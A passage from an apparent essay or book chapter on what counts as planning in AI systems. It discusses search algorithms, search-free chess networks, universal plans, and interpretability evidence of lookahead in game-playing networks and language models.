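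A defender of the criterion could argue instead that a system may plan on a familiar problem, but that we should call it a planner only if it could also handle unfamiliar ones. That is a sensible use of the word, as long as the system doesn't have to handle every unfamiliar problem. Fast Downward can take on any domain described in PDDL, but it could do nothing with an ARC-AGI-3 game or a hospital's rules written in English. Software that only schedules deliveries can handle even fewer kinds of problem, and people still say it plans the deliveries.

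## The view that planning requires search and lookahead

Programs such as Fast Downward can handle domains they weren't specifically designed for because they search, comparing alternative courses of action before choosing one. Cognitive scientists who define planning as simulating and comparing outcomes consider something like this search essential, and so do many critics of language models. On their view, a system that produces an answer without comparing alternatives isn't planning, however good the answer is.

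Lookahead is a weaker requirement than search. It means using a representation of later states or moves to choose the current move, so a chess player who pictures a single line of play and follows it is looking ahead, even without comparing it to other lines.

### How a program searches

The simplest method is breadth-first search, which keeps a list, called the frontier, of states it has reached but not yet explored.

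1. Put the initial state on the frontier.
2. Take the oldest state off the frontier and expand it, which means working out the state that each applicable action would produce.
3. Discard any state that the program has reached before.
4. If a new state satisfies the goal, stop and read back the actions that led to it. Otherwise, add the new states to the end of the frontier and return to step 2. If the frontier is empty, there is no plan.

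In the three-block example, C starts on A, and A and B stand on the table. Expanding this state gives two new ones, in which the hand holds either C or B. From the state where it holds C, the hand can put C on the table, stack it on B or return it to A. The last of these leads back to the start, so the program discards it. The search spreads outwards like this:

| Actions from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
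|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

There are 22 states in total, including nine in which the hand holds a block, and the goal is one of the last four. Discarding repeats saves a lot of work even here, since there are 142 six-action sequences from the start and only one reaches the goal.

A* search expands even fewer states by taking the most promising state off the frontier instead of the oldest. It picks the state with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of actions so far and *h* is an estimate of how many more are needed. A simple estimate for Blocksworld is two actions for every block that isn't in its final position, or one if the hand already holds it. Putting C on the table as the second action gives a state with *f* = 2 + 4 = 6, while stacking it on B gives 2 + 6 = 8. With this estimate, A* expands at most eight states before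 it takes the goal off the frontier, compared with at least 15 for breadth-first search.

### The constant-time argument

The best reason to require search is that a good-looking first move is often a mistake. Stacking A on B early satisfies half the goal, and nothing in the current state marks it as wrong. A system can find the problem by following the consequences of that move and of another, then comparing them. Planning is also PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a quick rule that gives the right first move for every problem. A system that always answers after the same small amount of work will therefore probably have to guess on some problems.

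In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar argument against language models. A model takes about the same time to produce each token, whatever the question, and they argue that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any theorem that follows, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. A language model that answers with one word takes about as long on a hard theorem as on an easy one.

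The argument works for one-word answers, because a fixed amount of computation can't solve problems of unlimited difficulty. But a computer processor also takes roughly constant time for each instruction, and computers can still search. The total computation depends on how many steps the system takes, and a reasoning model can take tens of thousands before it answers. Extra steps can make a large difference, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest Petri-net questions.

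Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply, saying that step-by-step prompts and training change the nature of the original prompt or training. They are right, but developers now routinely train their leading models this way, so we can learn little about these models from a limit on models without such training.

The sceptics' better rejoinder is that longer traces don't necessarily mean more work on harder problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write out A* searches of mazes before giving a route. The length of the model's trace closely tracked the length of the real A* search on mazes like those in training (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not on a different kind of maze (0.02). They also gave the model 100 grids without walls. It solved five, and often filled its 32,000-token limit without reaching an answer.

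In their paper against calling traces "thinking", Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may work as a learned addition to the prompt. Adding certain strings of text to a question makes a correct answer more likely, even if the strings don't describe steps a person could follow.

This result is a good reason not to treat a long trace as a sign of careful search. It doesn't support the constant-time argument, though, which concerns how much computation a model can do. A model that writes 32,000 tokens about an empty grid has more than enough computation and is wasting it. The result also comes from a small model trained on one type of maze, but in Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces for longer plans.

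### Solving Blocksworld without search

Not every valid plan requires search. The standard Blocksworld recipe is to unstack everything and rebuild. A program that follows it compares the current positions with the goal, but never has to choose between possible futures. In the three-block example, it produces the same six-action plan that A* finds.

In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux showed that methods like this take time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second and produced plans at most twice as long as necessary.

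Finding the shortest plan is harder because blocks can obstruct one another. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Each of A and C is sitting where the other has to go, so one of them has to wait on the table. The recipe puts both there and takes eight actions, when six would be enough. *Blocks World Revisited*, also by Slaney and Thiébaux, calls this a deadlock. Comparing alternatives becomes useful when many deadlocks overlap, because the planner then has to find the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all.

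So the case for requiring search is much stronger for shortest plans than for valid ones.

### Chess from a trained network

Chess is a harder test because nobody knows a simple recipe for winning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching during the game. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, which is about 8,864 days of engine time.

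Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. During a game, the network scores every legal move, and the program plays the highest-scoring one.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Its rating against other programs was 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting every move of the solution right. The chess program AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

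Ruoss and colleagues had "without search" in their paper's title in February 2024, but by October they had renamed it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The phrase needs some qualification, because the program compares about 30 alternatives on a typical turn, although each is only one move long. A version that predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly avoids this comparison. In tests with smaller networks, it solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that scores every move, though most of this gap seems to come from its having less training data.

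The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all lead to an almost certain win, their scores are nearly identical, so the program could start on one winning line, switch to another on the next turn and eventually fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule: if the top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. A search engine thus chose some of the moves, but only after the network had reached an overwhelmingly winning position on its own.

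Search still makes a chess program much stronger. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 by itself, and the full program was rated 2470 with search. For Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, the ratings were 2418 and 2858. The transformer was also much weaker than the Stockfish version it learned from.

These results show that a program can play very strong chess without an explicit search procedure, but not whether the network looks ahead to later moves internally as it computes each score. Researchers can investigate that only by examining the network's activations.

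### Universal plans

Robotics researchers had already proposed eliminating search at the moment of action. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, described a plan that specifies a response to every anticipated situation instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A planning program builds the plan in advance, and the robot then repeatedly checks its situation and carries out the matching response.

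For the three-block goal, a complete universal plan needs only 22 entries. In one of them, the robot unstacks C when C is on A and the hand is empty. Starting from that situation, the entries can produce the usual six-action plan. If a child then knocks A off the finished tower, the robot finds the entry that matches the situation and picks A up again without replanning.

Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans would usually be far too big. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has *a* actions and can take any combination of them, there are (2*ᵃ*)^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. There are at most 16*ᵍ*(*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits with *g* logic gates, because there are 16 types of gate and a limited number of ways to wire them together. For there to be as many circuits as plans, *g* has to be on the order of 2ⁿ, which is about a billion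 gates for a robot with 30 sensors.

In Ginsberg's example, a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a system that solved the problem efficiently, though he denied that it used a universal plan. Ginsberg's counting argument is weak because it applies to typical universal plans, which are jumbles of unrelated responses, while useful plans often have a pattern. For example, the Blocksworld recipe is only a few lines long, but it gives a sensible response to every one of the about 8 million situations that nine blocks allow.

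But not every planning problem has such a pattern. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that universal plans can't in general be small, fast and certain to reach any reachable goal. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty, doesn't collapse. The task becomes easy if the plan can be large or slow. A designer can store the best action for every state in an enormous table, or have the system run a full search at every step and carry out only the first action of the resulting plan.

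The second option works only if the search always finds a shortest plan. Suppose a robot has to open a door, and a light switch has no effect on the door. With the light on, the robot's planner returns "turn the light off, open the door". The robot turns the light off and plans again, and the planner returns "turn the light on, open the door". Both plans are valid, but the robot will flip the switch forever. The chess network had much the same problem in won games, because it also chose each move without a record of the line it had been following.

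### Whether earlier search counts

A defender of the search criterion can say that someone or something did search in all these cases, but earlier. People worked out the Blocksworld recipe, Stockfish evaluated billions of chess moves, and a planner built the robot's table. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans in much this way, as stored responses that use more memory to save time. A rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989), also distinguishes plans that store the results of earlier planning from those that specify a response to every situation.

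If search done earlier counts, the criterion excludes very little. A lookup table of five-block solutions would qualify if a search program had filled it in, and so would a cook following a recipe someone else had tested. It seems more natural to say that the planning happened during the search, and that looking up a solution or following the recipe uses the results.

The chess network does more than replay Stockfish's results. Almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, and the network has to evaluate them itself. Stockfish's searches explain how the network got so good, but it doesn't run them to choose a move in a new position. Similarly, years of calculating variations presumably helped human experts to recognise good moves at a glance, but they aren't calculating when they do so.

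The narrower claim that we should expect a general-purpose planner to be able to search is easier to defend. The result from Jonsson and colleagues suggests that a system able to handle every planning problem would need either impractical amounts of storage or computation that grows with the problem's difficulty. Search is the obvious way to do that computation. But the result doesn't show that a planner stops planning whenever it uses a shortcut.

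In Ginsberg's example of what stored responses can miss, someone is trying to stack two blocks at a particular spot, but a baby keeps moving the first block while the person fetches the second. A simple table of responses would send the person back to the first block every time. A real person would soon try carrying both blocks together, or perhaps lock the baby in the bathroom.

### Whether reasoning traces are search

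Reasoning traces often look like search. When DeepSeek-R1 works on a planning problem, it proposes actions, lists their effects, writes "wait" when a precondition fails, and tries something else. But a model could produce this kind of text without using it to find the answer.

Some researchers have tried to make language models search in writing. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), from Google DeepMind, compares two methods. In external search, a conventional program builds the tree of possible moves, and the language model guides the program. In internal search, the model writes out the tree itself as a sequence of tokens before choosing a move. Search made the models much stronger at several board games, and they reached grandmaster level in chess.

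In a 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues question a related method called Tree of Thoughts, in which a program prompts a model for several partial solutions and decides which to pursue. They say its "tree" is really a way to generate varied prompts, which people have to set up differently for each problem. This is a fair complaint about how much help the model gets, but a program that keeps several partial solutions and chooses among them is still searching. If a language model supplies the candidates, the program and the model are doing the search together.

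*Beyond Semantics* is the most careful test of whether a written search has to be a real one. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the A* trace and the route. The trace recorded every square that A* added to its frontier or finished exploring, with its *g* and *h* values. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every line of a model's trace.

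The models sometimes gave a valid route after an invalid trace. This was rare when the model trained on branching mazes without loops was tested on similar mazes, where 97.7% of its valid routes followed a valid trace. In another experiment with a smaller training set, the model solved only 16.2% of the mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, and 51.8% of its valid routes on those mazes followed a valid trace.

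Valmeekam and colleagues then trained new models on swapped traces, so each maze came with its own correct route but a different maze's search record. The table shows how often the models found a valid route, and includes a later experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on general language.

| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on routes only | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
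|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, branching | Branching | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small, branching | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small, branching | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Small, random walls | Random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Small, random walls | Open caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, branching | Branching | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, branching | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
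| Qwen3-8B, branching | Open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The small models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on matching ones, and sometimes much better. None of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were solving, so they weren't finding their routes by following the written search. Writing a trace still helped them greatly compared with training on routes alone.

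Further training that rewarded correct answers didn't make the traces more trustworthy. In the small model trained on mazes with random walls and matching traces, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid routes that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that a trace can help a model without being a search, but they don't show that models trained on matching traces didn't use the traces they wrote. Those models were trained on different data and may have solved the mazes in a different way. The validity test also rejects a whole trace for one malformed line, even though the model may still have relied on the rest of it. Malformed lines were the most common first error in the models trained on matching traces.

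The results for Qwen3-8B are a reason for caution about applying the small-model findings to large models. It did better with matching traces than with swapped ones on every type of maze, and all of its valid routes in branching and long-corridor mazes followed valid traces. Swapped traces gave it almost no advantage over training on routes alone, and they made it much worse on open caves. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, but the two sets of results look quite different on whether swapped traces are useful. Qwen3-8B may have seen similar mazes before, which would help explain its high scores without any traces. It is also a small model by 2026 standards, and nobody can check a frontier model's English trace as exactly as an A* record.

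### Learning to backtrack

There is better evidence that models can learn to use backtracking, a basic part of many search methods. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models on both failed and successful attempts. When a model made a mistake, a checking program identified it, and the researchers turned it into a training example of returning to an earlier step.

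One task was to find a route through a hidden network of locations. The model could see only the moves available from its current location, so it could not work out the route in advance from the description, and a legal move might lead to a dead end several moves later. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 300 examples, solved 72.7 percentage points more of the test problems than one trained only on successful routes. On Blocksworld, where the plans were often much longer than those in training, the gain was 13 points.

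Backtracking clearly has a function in this task, because the model has to return to a suitable location and try another way. The model determines when to go back and how far, but the surrounding software carries out the return by removing the abandoned steps from the model's context and, in some versions, adding a note about what went wrong. Beresnev and colleagues also cite studies that found backtracking useful on some tasks and not on others.

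The evidence is less direct for frontier models. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the system preserved its reasoning, which suggests that the content of that reasoning matters. But the preserved text might mostly have helped the model remember the rules of each game rather than compare possible moves. A more direct test would be to edit a trace halfway through, for instance by deleting the part where the model finds that a move leads to a dead end, and see whether it then makes that move.

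## Evidence of lookahead inside game-playing networks

Researchers have tested for lookahead in the activations of game-playing networks that have no built-in search and produce no reasoning trace. The best-studied of these networks play Sokoban or chess.

### The thinking-time test

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without built-in planning. They trained recurrent networks, which carry activations from one move to the next, to play Sokoban by trial and error. The networks received rewards for getting boxes onto targets, but had no model of the game for simulating moves. The main network ran its three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen.

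Guez and colleagues tested for three effects that planning should have, rather than defining it by a system's inner workings. First, a planner should generalise to new situations. The network trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Second, a planner should learn from relatively little data. After the network trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller network. Third, a planner should benefit from extra computation time. When the researchers made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

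The thinking-time result is the strongest evidence, because a stored response would not improve with a delay. But the extra steps might help partly because the network passes information mostly between nearby squares and needs time to combine information from across the board. A system can also plan without performing better when given more time. In the four-in-a-row experiments, people with more time searched deeper but played no better.

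### Reading and changing a plan

In probing, researchers train a separate model, usually a very simple one, to predict something from a network's activations, such as where a box will go. The activations can contain a copy of the board, and the probe may work out the answer from that copy even if the network hasn't. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw board alone, or on the activations of an untrained network.

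Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on a Sokoban network of the same design. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square, and did far better than a probe given the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes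 from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

The arrows also showed routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. In others, the route from a box switched to a different target. These are selected examples, so the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them. But when Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra internal steps. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as it developed these representations.

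For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then took the long route to solve the level, for each layer they changed.

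| What had two routes | Probe's patterns | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

So the representations influence what the network does. But Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" signal at every step, so these results don't show that the network would have stayed on the long route without it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases on average. When they tried all three other directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. One reason for the difference is that the network resisted pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall. When the researchers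 stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles before it makes an irreversible push. The plan they decoded changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the network seems to have learned to circle to gain more time for planning. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The two-layer network started with less complete plans but caught up over the next few moves.

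### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025), explains much of how the network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent future movement. For example, a high number in one grid means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what these 59 grids had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

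The network's weights extend a route by spreading high numbers from one square to the next, starting from both the boxes and the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes appear in the activations at first, but each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains active. Removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

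In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense. The later study shows that the network can hold competing routes at the same time and select one, but the numbers along a route don't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

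The network therefore fails the 2024 definition if evaluating a plan means scoring it. That reading seems too strict, because breadth-first search also finds short plans without scoring them, by reaching them first, and it clearly counts as search.

### Later moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Like the search-free chess transformer, it learned from the results of search but runs no search program when it chooses a move.

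Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where lookahead should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved, that a much smaller network found difficult, and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's move, and that information should affect its choice of move.

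Both predictions held across the puzzles. The rook's move is the third, counting a move and the reply to it as two moves. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

To test whether Leela used this information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the original. They then measured the change in the log odds of the original winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela gives to that move.

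| Square whose activations they replaced | Average fall in log odds | Effect on a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of the third move | 1.88 | Falls to 13% |
| Most influential of 61 other squares | 0.55 | Falls to 37% |

The 61 squares exclude the first move's destination and the square where the puzzle had changed, both of which would matter even without lookahead.

Another experiment tested whether the network used the consequences of the third move. Some of Leela's components pass information between squares that a particular type of piece could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook components from passing on information from the square the rook moved to, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce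 a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the components for other pieces had little effect.

These results are good evidence of lookahead in the selected puzzles, but they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles.

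### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and found effects from the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh. How much the later moves mattered depended heavily on the type of position.

Cruz also took 609 puzzles in which Leela was split about evenly between two first moves. Disrupting the activations for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. Part of this increase is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to one and lowering one raises others. Still, the result suggests that Leela represents a continuation for each candidate move and that both continuations affect the choice.

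Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network evaluates candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. That is a kind of comparison, though quite different from a program expanding one position after another. The network can also misjudge easy positions. In one, it gave 28.8% to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to another move. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern.

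In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would have chosen after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Leela still showed signs of lookahead on these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved, and interventions on later moves still had an effect.

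Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So a network can represent a winning line and still not play it. People can have a similar bias. The volunteers in Huys and colleagues' experiment often gave up on a sequence after a large loss, even when continuing would have left them better off.

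### Lookahead or pattern recognition

Leela may only have learned patterns that span several moves, such as "a knight sacrifice on g6 works if the rook can reach h4". Recognising that pattern would also make h4 important and let a probe predict the rook's move. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. But the same component carries information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves, which is one reason to doubt that Leela stores a separate pattern for each case.

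The case against mere pattern recognition is stronger for Sokoban, because researchers have found the weights that extend a route step by step. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. A network that had only stored patterns from small boards would be unlikely to solve such a large level after such a simple change.

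Either way, both networks meet the definition of lookahead at least some of the time, which weakens the argument that a system can't be planning if it has no search program and writes nothing down.

Jenner and colleagues point out that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly. Like most language models, Leela is a transformer, but it trained on a single game, with search results to learn from. Researchers also know where to look in Leela, because each square of the board has its own activations. With a language model, they first have to work out where it might represent a later word. Rhyming poems make this easier, because the end of one line limits which words can end the next.

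## The view that planning is fitting earlier steps to a later goal

Researchers who study the internals of language models mostly count a system as planning if it represents a later outcome and that representation shapes the steps leading to it. This criterion does not require search or a valid plan. Someone who buys eggs on Thursday because they mean to bake a cake on Saturday meets it, whether or not they considered other cakes.

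### The rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

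To find out which had happened, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the model. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced the features that contributed to "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

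When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the ending. Their tracing suggests that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a". In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time. Only the change at the newline affected the last word. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, a couplet about moonlight now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

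Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may sometimes improvise. Their examples show that a planning mechanism exists, as they claim, but not how often the model uses it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as some evidence that the model tries out alternatives before acting. This slightly overstates what the experiments found. Two candidate words were active at the same time, but nothing shows that the model compared the lines they would lead to.

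### Why decoding a later word is not enough

Earlier studies mostly trained probes to predict later words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such probes can't establish planning. They imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the number three places ahead, because the current number determines it. But the model only has to add two each time, and it doesn't select any number to fit a later one.

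On this view, a representation that causes a later word counts as planning only if it also affects the steps before that word. Take the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model's activations at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would still write "is", which fits any capital, so the representation doesn't affect the step before "Austin".

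Three research groups have tried to turn this into a definition.

- Nainani and colleagues require two properties of a feature. It has future-token encoding if a later word is among the words it most directly promotes. It has precursor influence if subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next word, changes at least one word between that word and the later one, and removes the later word from the text. The model is planning if the same feature has both properties.
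- Hanna and Ameisen require a representation of a word or concept, *t*, that meets two conditions. The forward condition is that, after an input of *n* tokens, the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1. The backward condition is that it also causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words that make *t* fit.
- Jim Maar and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, define forward planning as creating early representations of some property of a later word, and backward planning as using them to generate the words in between. Planning succeeds if the representations cause the later word and the words in between make it more likely.

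These definitions differ in what they count as a goal. Nainani and colleagues look for a particular word, such as "habit", while Maar and colleagues accept a rhyming sound. The definitions also differ in what they require of the steps in between. Nainani and colleagues only require the intermediate words to change, so a change that merely disrupted the sentence could in principle qualify. They try to prevent this by excluding cases where the altered text is nonsense.

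Nainani and colleagues also exclude any case where the later word already appears in the prompt, because they can't tell planning from copying in those cases. This makes sense for poems, but it would rule out a Blocksworld problem, where the prompt states the goal. It would also leave out a large part of ordinary planning, in which people work toward goals they have been given.

### "An accountant"

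In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model has to produce only one word, "a" or "an", before it reaches the goal, a noun. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". A model can reliably choose the right article only if it has already worked out the noun. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". The largest, with 14 billion, correctly predicted "an" more than 80% of the time.

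In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted features for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". Hanna and Ameisen also multiplied the features' activity by five on sentences the models had got wrong, and the models then did much better. Neither change made much difference to sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and probably what the models would have written by default.

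Hanna and Ameisen use sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer will be 1. These sentences address the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, with no separate steps to fit together. It's much harder to see "is 1" as a single word. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so being able to calculate the answer wasn't enough to make the verb fit it.

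Nainani and colleagues found longer-range examples in computer code. Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. While the model was predicting a comma, a feature for the "1" eight tokens later was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the code didn't specify which element to sort by and failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for the "2" in *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 made the model replace the formula with an incorrect function that called itself. On other, similar tasks, the same model improvised.

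### Conflicting results on rhyme

Researchers have since tested rhyming in many models with openly available weights. Their studies include *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), whose conclusions look hard to reconcile. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Study | Models | Conclusion about rhyming |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | It improvises |
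| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B | They often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | They all plan |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Only Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the newline |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Changing the newline doesn't redirect the rhyme |

Much of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" line but replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" line, then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer.

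| Model | Changed at the first line's last word | Changed at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

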